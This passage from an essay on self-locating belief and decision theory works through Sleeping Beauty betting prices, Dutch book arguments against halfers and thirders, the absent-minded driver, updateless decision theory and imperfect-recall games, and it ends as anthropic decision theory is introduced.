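| Double halfer who drops excluded worlds | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Blue paper would have had the same effect, so this halfer knows before she opens her eyes that she will lower her credence in heads to 1/3 whichever color she sees. The philosopher R. A. Briggs counts this instability against halfers. Under self-sampling, the color makes no difference. After heads she was certain to see Monday's color, while after tails each color had an even chance of being the one at a randomly chosen waking. The reduced weight on tails exactly offsets the loss of the heads world she has ruled out. But self-sampling also brings back Lewis's credence of 2/3 in heads once she learns that it is Monday.

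### What Beauty would pay for a coupon

Arguments about credence alone seem to end in a choice between odd results, so a natural next step is to consider what the credences would lead Beauty to do. Suppose that each time she wakes, someone offers to sell her a coupon for £x that pays £1 if the coin landed tails and nothing if it landed heads. She knows about the offers in advance, and she is sure that if she wakes twice she will make the same choice both times.

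Let t be her credence in tails. If she follows causal decision theory, she considers only the coupon in front of her. Buying is worth

t·(1 − x) − (1 − t)·x = t − x

so the most she will pay is t. That is 2/3 for a thirder and 1/2 for a halfer.

If she follows evidential decision theory, she counts the coupon at the other waking too. If she buys and the coin landed tails, she will own two coupons, each bringing a profit of 1 − x. Buying is therefore worth

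t·2(1 − x) − (1 − t)·x = 2t − (1 + t)·x

and her highest price is 2t/(1 + t). For a halfer this is 1/(3/2), or 2/3. For a thirder it is (4/3)/(5/3), or 4/5.

We can also work out how much she should expect to win over the whole experiment, using only the fair coin. If she buys at every waking, she loses x after heads and makes 2(1 − x) after tails, so her total expected winnings are

½·(−x) + ½·2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

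This is zero when x is 2/3. If she buys every time, she makes an average profit below that price and an average loss above it. For example, she gains an average of 10p at a price of 60p and loses an average of 12.5p at 75p.

| Beauty | Highest price | At 60p | At 75p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder, causal | 2/3 | buys | declines |
| Halfer, causal | 1/2 | declines | declines |
| Halfer, evidential | 2/3 | buys | declines |
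| Thirder, evidential | 4/5 | buys | buys |

The causal halfer misses a profit at 60p, and the evidential thirder buys at a loss at 75p. The causal thirder and the evidential halfer do as well as they can. Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) shows more generally that when payoffs simply add up, a causal thirder always maximizes her overall expected payout, but a causal halfer sometimes doesn't.

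The causal thirder and the evidential halfer arrive at 2/3 for different reasons. The thirder thinks tails is twice as likely as heads, while the halfer thinks her decision buys twice as many coupons if the coin landed tails. Because both make the same purchases, Armstrong concludes that we can't infer either Beauty's credences or her decision theory from her choices alone.

### Certain losses

Christopher Hitchcock argued in 2004 that halfers face a worse problem than missing an average profit of 10p, because their credences lead them to accept a Dutch book. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent will accept one at a time, although together they guarantee her a loss. If an agent's credences lead her to accept one, many philosophers take this as a sign that something is wrong with those credences.

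The bookie mustn't use information that Beauty lacks. Otherwise he could guarantee that a thirder loses money. He could charge her £15 on Sunday for a ticket that pays £30 on heads, and £20 on Monday for a ticket that pays £30 on tails. She would pay £35 and get back £30 however the coin landed. But this works only if he makes no offer on Tuesday, and if Beauty knows that he won't, she can infer from his offer that it is Monday. Her credence in tails then drops to 1/2, and she refuses to pay £20. If he instead sells her a tails ticket at every waking, she ends up £5 ahead when the coin lands tails.

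Hitchcock's solution is to have the bookie go to sleep under the same protocol as Beauty, with the same drug. He then has to make the same offer whenever they wake. His bets work as follows, with her net gain in pounds:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday: pay £15 for a ticket worth £30 on tails | −15 | +15 |
| Monday: pay £10 for a ticket worth £20 on heads | +10 | −10 |
| Tuesday: the same again, if she wakes | | −10 |
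| Total | −5 | −5 |

If Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2, she thinks all of these tickets are fairly priced, and the bookie can add a few pence to each to make sure she accepts. A causal thirder accepts on Sunday but not on waking, when she expects to lose an average of £3.33 on the ticket.

As Frank Arntzenius had already noticed, these bets are a problem for a halfer only if she is a causal decision theorist. A halfer who follows evidential decision theory expects that, if the coin landed tails and she buys the waking ticket, she buys it twice and loses £20. She therefore values the ticket at ½ × £10 − ½ × £20, or −£5, and doesn't buy it.

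Briggs constructed a counterpart for evidential thirders. On Sunday, Beauty bets £15 at even odds on heads. At each waking, the bookie offers her a bet that loses £20 on heads and wins £5 on tails, which is the same as 25 of our coupons at 80p each. Since 80p is the highest price an evidential thirder will pay, a few pence will again persuade her to accept. She ends up £5 down either way, because after heads she wins £15 and loses £20, and after tails she loses £15 and wins £5 twice.

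Briggs also proved that causal thirders and evidential halfers can't fall for a Dutch book of this kind. Suppose a bet pays X(w) each time she accepts it in world w. Both of them accept it exactly when

Σ P(w)·N(w)·X(w) > 0

For the causal thirder, N(w) comes from her credences, because she gives more credence to worlds with more wakings. For the evidential halfer, it comes from the payoff, because she expects to accept the bet N(w) times. Briggs shows that anyone who bets in this way avoids a sure loss, provided that she starts with coherent probabilities for the worlds and updates them properly. So if Beauty wants this protection, she should be a thirder if she is a causal decision theorist and a halfer if she is an evidential one.

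Leaving out money doesn't help. We could ask instead which credence would make Beauty's beliefs most accurate. A common measure of inaccuracy is the squared distance between a credence and the truth, so if h is her credence in heads, she scores (1 − h)² when the coin lands heads and h² when it lands tails, and a low score is good. If we add up the scores from all her wakings, the expected total is

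½·(1 − h)² + ½·2h²

which is lowest when h is 1/3. If we average the scores within each world, the 2 disappears and the best h is 1/2. Briggs argues that causal decision theorists should prefer the total and evidential decision theorists the average, which gives the same split as the bets.

A halfer can therefore answer Hitchcock by giving up causal decision theory, as *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) does. The paper concedes that a causal halfer will accept the losing bets, and argues that causal decision theory is unsuitable for the problem because a Beauty who follows it believes that she may choose anything on the other day. But the theory doesn't require that belief. She can be certain that she makes the same choice on both days and still ignore the other day's result when comparing her options, since nothing she does now will change it.

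### A certain loss for evidential Beauties

Evidential halfers are safe from both Hitchcock's bets and Briggs's. But Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, found a case where evidential decision theorists accept bets that guarantee a loss, whether they are halfers or thirders.

In Conitzer's case, Beauty always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, with the usual loss of memory in between. Only the color of her room varies. The researchers toss two fair coins. The first decides whether Monday's room is white or black. The second has a side marked "grey" and a side marked "opposite". If it lands grey, Tuesday's room is grey, and if it lands opposite, Tuesday's room is black after a white Monday and white after a black one. The four results are equally likely:

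| Coins | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| White, grey | white | grey |
| White, opposite | white | black |
| Black, opposite | black | white |
| Black, grey | black | grey |

Suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. She can rule out the last row, and each of the other three rows contains exactly one white waking. Conitzer argues that halfers and thirders should therefore agree that each of these three rows has a probability of 1/3. The result is "opposite" in two of them, so she gives that result a probability of 2/3. The same is true, with the colors exchanged, if she wakes in a black room.

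The bookie makes his first offer before the experiment. Beauty can spend £20 on a ticket that pays £42 if the second coin lands grey. The chance of grey is one half, so the ticket is worth £21 on average and she buys it.

He makes his second offer each time she wakes in a white or black room, and never in a grey one. For £24, she can buy a ticket that pays £33 if the second coin landed opposite. To a causal decision theorist in the white room this is worth 2/3 of £33, which is £22, so she declines. An evidential decision theorist reasons that the two colors are perfectly symmetrical, and that if she buys here she would also buy in a black room. If the coin landed opposite, one of her two wakings is in a black room, so she buys two tickets and makes £9 on each. If it landed grey, she buys only this one and loses £24. Her expected gain is

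2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = £4

and she buys. She does the same in the black room, for the same reason. If the second coin landed grey, she has made £22 on the first ticket and lost £24 on the second. If it landed opposite, she has lost £20 on the first and made £18 on the other two. She is always £2 down. The bookie needs to know nothing except the color of the room, so he can sleep and wake with her as before, and she can know his whole plan from the start.

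Conitzer attributes Beauty's mistake to the worlds she leaves out. In the white room, she counts the returns on tickets that she would buy in black rooms. But she has ruled out the only world where a ticket bought in a black room loses, which has black on Monday and grey on Tuesday, so she counts only the good black-room purchases. On Sunday she could have seen that buying the second ticket at every opportunity loses £3 on average.

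Briggs's proof doesn't cover Conitzer's case because it assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking. In the original problem, she expects to choose alike at exactly the wakings she can't tell apart. An evidential halfer multiplies the payoff by the number of these wakings, and a causal thirder multiplies the probability by it, with the same result. In Conitzer's case, the white and black wakings are similar enough for her choices to be correlated, but she can tell them apart. She still multiplies the payoff, and she doesn't have a halfer's credence to offset this.

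An evidential decision theorist could escape by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about black rooms, but Conitzer thinks this is implausible. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right as well, unless we know a reason why the side should matter. We could also add to the story that a brain scan has shown Beauty that color doesn't influence her decisions. The link doesn't have to be perfect, since at these prices she will buy the second ticket as long as buying it in one room raises the probability of buying it in the other by more than 1/3.

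The argument doesn't need amnesia either. In another version, two psychological twins share a bank account and want it to be as full as possible. One wakes whenever Beauty would have woken in the white room, and the other whenever she would have woken in the black room. If both are evidential decision theorists, the same bets cost their account £2. Conitzer admits that a guaranteed loss is less clearly a sign of irrationality when it involves two people, since rational players in a Prisoner's Dilemma can also end up worse off than they need to be. Unlike the twins, though, those players want different things.

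Conitzer says these bets don't seem to apply to evidential decision theory when a choice is evidence about something in the surroundings, such as a predictor's decision, rather than about a similar choice made elsewhere. Sleeping Beauty does involve similar choices, so a halfer who adopts evidential decision theory to avoid the certain loss from Hitchcock's bets faces another certain loss.

### Whether bets reveal what Beauty believes

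A halfer might instead accept that Beauty should bet as if heads had a probability of 1/3, but deny that her credence in heads should be 1/3. Bradley and Leitgeb defend this answer in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, arguing that bets are a poor guide to credence when the size or existence of a bet depends on the event it is about and the agent can't tell which bet she has been offered.

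In their first example, someone tosses a fair coin and then offers you an even bet on heads. The money is real if the coin landed tails, but if it landed heads, somebody has replaced all of it with forgeries that neither of you can detect. You should refuse, because you can only lose real money or win worthless paper. But the offer looks the same either way, so you have no reason to think the probability of heads is less than 1/2.

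Their second example is closer to Sleeping Beauty. After tails, you get two real offers of an even bet on heads, one after the other. After heads, you get one real offer and hallucinate another, in an order you don't know. Whenever an offer seems to arrive, there are four equally likely possibilities: the first real offer after tails, the second real offer after tails, the real offer after heads and the hallucination. With a stake of s, accepting is worth

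¼(−s) + ¼(−s) + ¼(s) + ¼(0) = −s/4

So you should refuse an even bet on heads even though your credence in heads is still 1/2. Bradley and Leitgeb then turn this case into Sleeping Beauty by replacing the hallucination with dreamless sleep and adding a drug so that you can't tell the first offer from the second.

Bradley and Leitgeb's examples do show that betting odds and credences can differ, but the last step of their argument is less convincing. A thirder would also give heads 1/2 in the hallucination case, because there are two indistinguishable experiences after heads and two after tails. Replacing the hallucination with sleep removes one of the two experiences after heads, and a thirder thinks this should lower Beauty's credence in heads. Bradley and Leitgeb treat the change as unimportant, but whether it matters is the point in dispute.

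They also need a reason for a halfer to refuse Hitchcock's waking tickets. They add the value of the Monday ticket (zero) to the value of the Tuesday ticket (negative), but that sum is the value of buying on both days. A causal halfer who considers only the ticket in front of her values it at ½ × 10 − ¼ × 10 − ¼ × 10, which is zero, so she has no reason to refuse it. To refuse, she would have to take the other day's ticket into account, as an evidential decision theorist does.

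Kai Draper and Joel Pust give a Dutch book that avoids these complications. The bookie makes his second offer after Beauty learns that it is Monday. She learns this exactly once however the coin lands, so the number of bets no longer depends on the coin, and she faces the same choice at no other waking. Suppose that on Sunday she pays £15 for a ticket worth £30 on tails. On Monday, if she follows Lewis, her credence in heads rises to 2/3, and she will pay £20 for a ticket worth £30 on heads. She has spent £35 and is certain to get back only £30. As Conitzer notes, this works whether she is a causal or an evidential decision theorist, but it doesn't work against a double halfer, because her credence in heads stays at 1/2.

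### Who loses the money

When Hitchcock's coin lands tails, Beauty makes £15 on her Sunday ticket, loses £10 on Monday and loses another £10 on Tuesday. Adding these amounts gives a loss of £5. It is reasonable to add them if all the money goes into one bank account and Beauty cares about the balance at the end of the week. Armstrong objects that the betting arguments depend on unargued assumptions of this kind. One is that she acts as one person across her wakings, and another is about how much she cares, at one waking, about what she gains or loses at another.

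Suppose the researchers paid in chocolate instead, and Beauty had to eat her winnings or give up part of that day's ration before going back to sleep. If she loses ten pieces on Monday and ten on Tuesday, she has lost twenty only as a total across the two days. On Tuesday she doesn't remember Monday's loss and isn't any hungrier because of it. If she cares at each waking only about that day, she is ten pieces worse off each time she wakes.

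The coupon calculation contains the same assumption. The total expected winnings of 1 − 3x/2 include a profit of 2(1 − x) after tails, which treats a pound on Tuesday as worth as much to her as a pound on Monday and counts both in full. An evidential Beauty relies on this assumption when she sets her price. A causal Beauty considers only the coupon she is about to buy, so she doesn't need it, but we do when we say the causal halfer made a mistake by refusing a coupon at 60p. If Beauty doesn't value her winnings at different wakings by their sum, the most she should pay may no longer be 2/3. The same applies to the incubator, where the two people created after tails would each have their own money.

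## Fixing a policy when copies share one payoff

That worry disappears if all the money goes into one account and Beauty, at every waking, wants only a large final balance. The balance is a fact about the world, so her outcomes need no centers. She still has to work out how her decisions at different wakings combine. This was easy with the coupon because each purchase added the same profit or loss whatever she did on the other day. In other problems, the value of one decision depends on what the agent does elsewhere, so she can be unsure how to choose even when she is sure what she wants.

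### The absent-minded driver

The best-known problem of this kind comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A man in a bar is planning his drive home. To get home he has to leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4. The first exit leads into a dangerous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same, and at the second he won't remember having passed the first. He knows all this before he sets out.

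If he must either exit at every junction or continue at every junction, he can't get home. Exiting gets him 0 and continuing gets him 1, so he plans to continue. When he reaches a junction, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, since his plan takes him past both. Exiting now seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, more than the 1 he gets by continuing. But if he exits at every junction, he never reaches the second, so this must be the first and he should continue, which returns him to his original plan and the same argument for exiting.

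He does better by randomizing. Suppose he continues with probability p at each junction. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

Tossing a coin at each junction gives him 1.25. The best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3.

Randomizing doesn't remove the puzzle, though. On this plan he reaches the second junction on two trips out of three, so over many trips three-fifths of the junctions he sees are first ones. Suppose he therefore has a credence of 3/5 that he is at the first. Holding that credence fixed, he considers a new probability p for this junction and any later one. If he is at the first, the new plan is worth 4p − 3p² as before. If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. Together that makes

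3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

which is greatest at p = 1/3. By this calculation, sticking to 2/3 is worth 1.6 and switching to 1/3 is worth 1.8. Yet a driver who continues with probability 1/3 at every junction averages only 1 per trip.

He would want to revise 1/3 too once he had adopted it, because his credence in being at the first junction would rise to 3/4 and the same calculation would now favor 1/2. The only policy he would never want to revise is to continue with probability 4/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19. These revisions are odd, as Piccione and Rubinstein stress, because his preferences haven't changed and he has learned nothing unexpected, since he was certain in the bar that he would reach a junction.

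### Changing one choice or both

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency. In their view, the driver at a junction decides only what to do there. He will reason the same way at the other junction, but he can't make that decision from where he is, so he should take it as given.

Suppose he continues with probability q at the other junction, and so has a credence of 1/(1 + q) that he is now at the first. If he is, continuing takes him to the second junction, where he can expect 4(1 − q) + q, or 4 − 3q, while exiting gets him nothing. If he is at the second, continuing gets him 1 instead of 4, a loss of 3. The advantage of continuing is therefore

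[(4 − 3q) − 3q] / (1 + q) = (4 − 6q) / (1 + q)

which is the same expression that Arbital's *absentminded driver* reaches by differentiating. When q is below 2/3 he should continue for certain, and when it is above 2/3 he should exit for certain. Neither fits with his using the same policy at both junctions. Only at q = 2/3 are the two options equally good, each worth 8/5, so that he has no reason to depart from his plan. He has no positive reason to keep to it either, since at that point any choice would do as well.

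This answer works only if he can randomize. If he can't, neither choice is stable, because he should exit if he expects to continue at the other junction and continue if he expects to exit there. Piccione and Rubinstein think the example is most paradoxical in this form, and they see no reason why a rational person must have a randomizing device.

They had described the same solution in their own paper and proved that the best advance plan always passes this test, but they reject the claim that it is the only correct way to think. In their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they ask why the driver should assume that changing his mind now has no bearing on what he does when exactly the same circumstances come up again. They are also unconvinced by Itzhak Gilboa's proposal to treat the driver as two agents, each equally likely to go first. That game has one solution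 in which both agents continue with probability 2/3, and another in which one always exits and the other always continues, for an average payoff of 2. The driver can't use the second solution because he can't give his two selves different instructions.

The solution also needs the right credences. A halfer would give each complete route its ordinary probability and divide it equally among the junctions on that route. Under the best plan, a third of trips end at the first exit and two-thirds reach the second junction, so his credence in being at the first is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. Continuing is worth 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3 and exiting is worth only 4/3, so he abandons the plan. As with Beauty's coupon, someone who considers only the choice in front of him needs a thirder's credences.

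If he instead assumes that he follows the same policy at both junctions, he can give each route its ordinary probability under that policy. The policy's value is then 4p − 3p² again, so he keeps p at 2/3. The driver who re-planned combined parts of both methods. He used a credence of 3/5, which already reflected that some trips pass two junctions, and then assumed that his decision governed both.

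Piccione and Rubinstein report a related oddity noticed by Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern. In the bar, the driver values his trip at 4/3 and would consider that a fair price for giving it up. At a junction, he expects 8/5 from the same plan and would refuse the offer. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, consider a passenger who makes no decisions, in a car that is equally likely to exit or continue at each junction. Before the trip, she thinks the probability that the car leaves at the first exit is 1/2. At a junction, if she counts junctions as the driver does, she puts it at 1/3. These are Beauty's probabilities for heads, since leaving at the first exit means one junction, as heads means one waking.

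Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, model the driver's uncertainty about time more fully, using six centered possibilities, one for each of the three destinations at each of two times. When the driver sees a junction, he can rule out only the possibility in which he has already taken the first exit. They conclude that he should continue with probability of about 0.53, and that only this policy protects him from a set of bets that would guarantee a loss.

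Someone commenting on a blog post about the driver in 2009 had reached the same number and then rejected it. It comes from maximizing (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), the average payoff per junction seen. That is the right quantity for pricing bets that someone offers at every junction, but it counts a night at home twice, once for each junction on the way there. Since the driver spends only one night anywhere, his average per trip seems the better guide:

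| How the driver chooses | Probability of continuing | Average payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Plans in the bar | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Varies only the present choice, as a thirder | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Maximizes the average per junction seen | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Re-plans for both junctions until he has no wish to change | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| Re-plans once for both junctions | 1/3 | 1.00 |

### Independence over locations

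The driver can't put a fixed value on continuing at the first junction, because that value depends on what he does at the second. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who discussed such puzzles on the forum LessWrong, argued that cases like this conflict with the independence axiom, one of the axioms behind expected utility. Under this axiom, you prefer A to B if and only if you prefer a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise to one that gives B with probability p and C otherwise. The usual justification is that only one of the possible worlds is actual. If C happens, A and B don't, so C shouldn't affect which of them you would rather have.

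In *Indexical Uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009), Dai points out that this justification fails when p is the probability of being at one location rather than another in the same world. Both locations are actual, and what happens at one can change the value of what happens at the other.

In his example, someone copies you in your sleep, and you and your copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works. Suppose exactly one of the two vaccines works, and you have no idea which. If you both press A, or both press B, there is a 50% chance that both of you are protected and a 50% chance that neither is. If you both press C, one of you is certain to be protected, so you press C.

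Let p be your credence that you are the original, and treat what each person receives as a possible result of a gamble. You would rather the original got vaccine B if the copy is getting A, and A if the copy is getting B. This violates Independence, which requires your preference between A and B at one location to be the same whatever happens at the other.

We could describe the result of pressing A as "both of us get vaccine A". That outcome has the same definite value whichever person you are, so your credence about which one you are no longer affects your choice. Dai concluded that an extended decision theory would need to give the probability of being at a location a new meaning, and that until then, it was unclear what people were disputing in cases like Sleeping Beauty.

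One reader replied by turning the example into a game. Two players in different rooms each have buttons marked "1", "2" and "my room number", and each wins $100 if they choose different numbers. The solution is obvious, and he asked what was supposed to be interesting about it. Dai answered that the game-theoretic solution comes from considering how the choices interact and does not use the probability of being in room 1.

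Centered worlds let us treat "I am the original" and "I am the copy" as different states, but we can't value what happens at each center separately when we want at least one of the two people to be protected. Another reader held that we can work out the utility of each state separately, because being at a different location is simply a different state of the world. That would be fine for someone who didn't know which of two worlds she was in, but as Dai said, here one world contains both people.

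A third reply gave an example with amnesia. You enter a room twice, and on the second visit you don't remember the first. Each time, button X pays $100 with probability p. Button Y pays $150 with the same probability, but can pay only once. If you press X both times, you expect 200p dollars. If you press Y both times, you expect 150(2p − p²), which is better only if p is below 2/3. Independence would favor Y for every p if each press offered $150 with probability p, since $150 is better than $100. The reader explained that Y doesn't offer this, because you may already have won the $150 on an earlier visit. When the gamble is stated correctly, independence doesn't favor either button.

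That account works well for the two buttons, where one visit physically affects the other. It helps less with the vaccines, because the original's injection does nothing to the copy's body and the two injections interact only through your preferences. But the vaccine case doesn't show that expected utility has broken down. Preferences over gambles on complete worlds, such as "both get A" and "one gets each", still satisfy independence. You just can't calculate a world's value by adding up values for each location, weighted by the chance of being there.

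### Choosing without updating

Vladimir Nesov's reply to Dai was that we should evaluate whole strategies instead of individual actions. There is then one decision to make, and being unable to tell two locations apart becomes a restriction on the available strategies, which must include the same action at both. (He also doubted that independence holds for ordinary uncertainty between worlds, a much more radical claim.)

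Dai had been developing a theory of this kind, updateless decision theory, and he applied it to the driver in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009), a post that takes its title from Aumann and colleagues. He wrote the whole trip as a short computer program that calls the driver's decision procedure at each junction and then returns the payoff. The driver works out which procedure would give the highest average payoff and follows it, which means exiting for a third of the procedure's random inputs. He never needs the probability that he is at the first junction.

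In general, let P(w | π) be the probability, judged without any information about one's location, that world w results if every copy follows policy π. The updateless agent chooses the policy that maximizes

Σ P(w | π)·U(w)

This sum does not refer to a center. It suits an agent with non-indexical preferences, like the driver. For a selfish agent, we would first have to decide what U(w) should be.

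An agent who doesn't update on her location can still use signs. When Anna and her copy worked the levers for the hospital, their best policy was to push up if the sign read "left" and down if it read "right". An updateless agent in either room follows that policy and earns the hospital the full $100. She uses the sign to find out which part of her policy applies, but not to change the weights she gives to different worlds. She also doesn't need to have made a plan beforehand. The people in the incubator had no chance to make one, but they can still work out which policy would have been best.

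Dai prefers this to the solution that Aumann and colleagues propose, which is more complicated, gives no answer when the driver can't randomize, and in some problems approves several policies, only one of which is the best plan. Piccione and Rubinstein call it obvious that a driver who can commit to the best plan should do so. But Dai finds updateless choice unsatisfying as an account of what the driver should believe, because it reaches the right decision without using the driver's beliefs about where he is.

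The proposal becomes more controversial when agents also decline to update on facts about the world. In counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for $100. If it lands heads, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicts you would have paid after tails. A policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays even after seeing the coin land tails. One of Dai's readers objected that by then the game is over, and money in a world that didn't happen is no use to anyone.

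The driver doesn't have to accept anything like this. His plan's payoff comes in the world he is actually in, and he learns nothing unexpected when he reaches a junction. So an agent can choose policies as Dai recommends when its copies are uncertain only about their location, and still update on the result of a coin toss in the ordinary way. Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, which is related to updateless choice, also starts from the ordinary probabilities of worlds.

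### When payoffs add up, and when they don't

In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer identifies a class of problems where an agent can consider one choice at a time without this trouble. He calls a version of Sleeping Beauty additive if Beauty's actions don't affect how often she wakes later or what she knows when she does, and if each action adds a fixed amount to the total payoff, whatever she does at other wakings.

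In additive problems, a causal decision theorist with a thirder's credences always maximizes her expected total. Each waking in world w contributes to a policy's expected total, calculated in advance, in proportion to P(w), the ordinary probability of that world. A thirder's credence in each waking, among those she can't tell apart, is also proportional to P(w), so she gives each waking the same relative weight it has in that total. A halfer divides P(w) among the wakings in w, so she gives too little weight to each waking in a world that has many.

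In Conitzer's example, which uses the standard coin, Beauty presses Left or Right at each waking. Left pays 3 if the coin landed heads, and Right pays 2 if it landed tails. A causal halfer values Left at 3/2 and Right at 1, so she presses Left. A causal thirder values Left at 1 and Right at 4/3, so she presses Right. Over the whole experiment, always pressing Left earns 3/2 on average and always pressing Right earns 2, because Right pays twice after tails.

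Without additivity, good credences no longer guarantee good results. James Shaw had used such a problem to argue against thirders. After heads, Beauty wakes once and gets $400 for Left or $200 for Right. After tails, she wakes four times. She gets $100 if she always presses Left and $200 if she always presses Right, and if she mixes them, the payment depends on which she pressed on Monday. Always pressing Left pays $250 on average, and always pressing Right pays $200. But suppose a causal thirder assumes that she presses the same button at all her other wakings. Whether that button is Left or Right, she calculates at each waking that pressing Right now is worth $20 more.

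Conitzer shows that this needn't be the fault of her credences, with a game that has no coin at all. Beauty wakes on three days, with no memory of the others, and her payment depends only on how many times she presses Right:

| Times she presses Right | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | $200 | $300 | $0 | $100 |

Everyone agrees that she should think the three days equally likely. Suppose, as before, that she assumes she presses the same button on the other two days. If she presses Left on both, pressing Right today raises her payment from $200 to $300. If she presses Right on both, pressing Right today raises it from $0 to $100. So she presses Right every day and gets $100, though always pressing Left would have earned her $200. Conitzer adds that she would have earned more if a mistaken belief about the game had led her to press Left, but nobody would take the higher earnings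 as evidence for the belief.

Her assumption about the other days matters a great deal. Suppose she presses Right with probability r on each day independently. The policy is then worth 200 + 300r − 1,200r² + 800r³ dollars. The best r is about 0.15, which is worth about $221, more than she could get by always pressing the same button. If she takes this policy as given on the other two days, there is some chance that she presses Right on exactly one of them, in which case pressing Right today would cost her $300. At the best r, this risk exactly balances the possible gains from pressing Right, so she has no reason to depart from the policy. But she also has no reason to depart from always pressing Right, because if she expects to press it on both other days, she should press it today as well. Checking one choice at a time can therefore keep her at a bad policy as well as at the best one.

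Conitzer is cautious about what his additivity result shows. A halfer can reply that once Beauty is awake, she should maximize her expected payoff given her present beliefs, and that she no longer cares what would have looked best on Sunday.

### Choice from within and the best plan

Conitzer, Caspar Oesterheld and others have since worked out in general when an agent deciding within the situation will follow the best advance plan. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) compares two tests of a policy. In the causal test, the agent has a thirder's credences and asks whether to change her action here, assuming that she follows the policy everywhere else. In the evidential test, she has a double halfer's credences and assumes that any change also applies in every situation she can't tell apart from this one, but nowhere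 else.

The best advance plan passes both tests. The driver's case shows why it passes the causal test. The advantage of continuing at one junction was (4 − 6q)/(1 + q), and its numerator is the slope of the plan's value, 4q − 3q². This slope is zero at the best plan, so a causal thirder sees no gain from changing her present action. Tewolde and colleagues prove that, in general, a policy passes the causal test exactly when its value doesn't slope upward in any direction the agent could move. Bad policies can therefore pass too, because the slope is also zero at a minimum. In the three-day game, pressing Right with a probability of about 0.85 passes the test, although it is worth only about $79, less than any other policy.

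The restriction in the evidential test protects evidential halfers from Conitzer's bets in the white and black rooms. Beauty paid £24 for the second ticket because she took buying it in one room as evidence that she would buy it in the other. If she takes her choice in the other room as given, the ticket is worth only £22 to her, so she declines it. But an evidential decision theorist needs some reason to ignore the evidence that her choice in one room provides about her choice in such a similar room.

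The value of a policy is a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's actions. Maximizing such polynomials is NP-hard, so nobody expects to find a fast method that finds the best policy in every case. This is one reason for interest in policies that merely pass a test, and *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) studies algorithms that search for policies passing the causal test. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, extend both tests to games with several players.

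These problems can also arise without memory disorders. The 2023 paper describes a system that recommends content on many people's phones, which can't communicate with one another for a day. If every phone follows the same fixed rule, all the users see the same content and the operator learns little about what they like. It would be better for each phone to choose at random, as the driver does.

All these results concern agents who face the same choice in several places, as exact copies do. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask whether the same approach works when something only predicts or resembles the agent. They start from the idea, also used by Neal, that a person facing Newcomb's boxes may be the predictor's simulation.

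If the predictor is right only 75% of the time, the best advance plan is still to take one box, which has an expected value of $750,000, against $251,000 for taking both. We can model this predictor as tossing a coin. After heads, it fills the opaque box or leaves it empty at random. After tails, it simulates the chooser and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. The chooser acts once after heads and twice after tails, just as Sleeping Beauty wakes. A thirder therefore has a credence of 1/3 that she is the simulation, and a halfer has a credence of 1/4. For a thirder who cares about the real person's money, taking one box is better by 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $332,667, even under causal decision theory.

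More complicated links may need more simulations. Suppose Dorothea and her twin Theodora are in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which Theodora chooses twice, with no memory of the first choice when she makes the second. Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate each time with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. The probability would be the same if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea for each choice and then, with probability 5/6, did what most of them did, and otherwise did the opposite. Dorothea could then be any of the six simulations or the real Dorothea, so her credence that she is the real one is 1/7. With these credences, if she follows causal decision theory, she has no reason to depart from the best advance policy.

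Only some links have the right mathematical form for an exact model of this kind. For others that vary smoothly with the agent's policy, Cooper and colleagues offer a more general rule for assigning credences, under which the best policy again passes the causal test. They suggest that an agent might have reason to identify with a prediction because it matches what she does, even if nobody is running a simulation. But if a predictor uses only statistics about people like Dorothea, it is hard to see why she should believe she is inside it, even though she can calculate as if she might be.

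Adjusting credences does not always make causal decision theory agree with the best plan. Cooper and colleagues show that if a tiny change in the agent's policy can abruptly change the other party's behavior, then in some problems no reasonable theory of self-locating credence produces that agreement.

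## Anthropic decision theory

Cooper and colleagues keep causal decision theory and look for self-locating credences that make its recommendations match the best advance plan. Armstrong's anthropic decision theory doesn't use those credences. It determines what Beauty should pay for her tails coupon without first settling how likely she should think tails is when she wakes. It relies on assumptions that halfers and thirders share: the coin is fair, Beauty will make the same choice at every waking, and she has preferences about how the experiment turns out.

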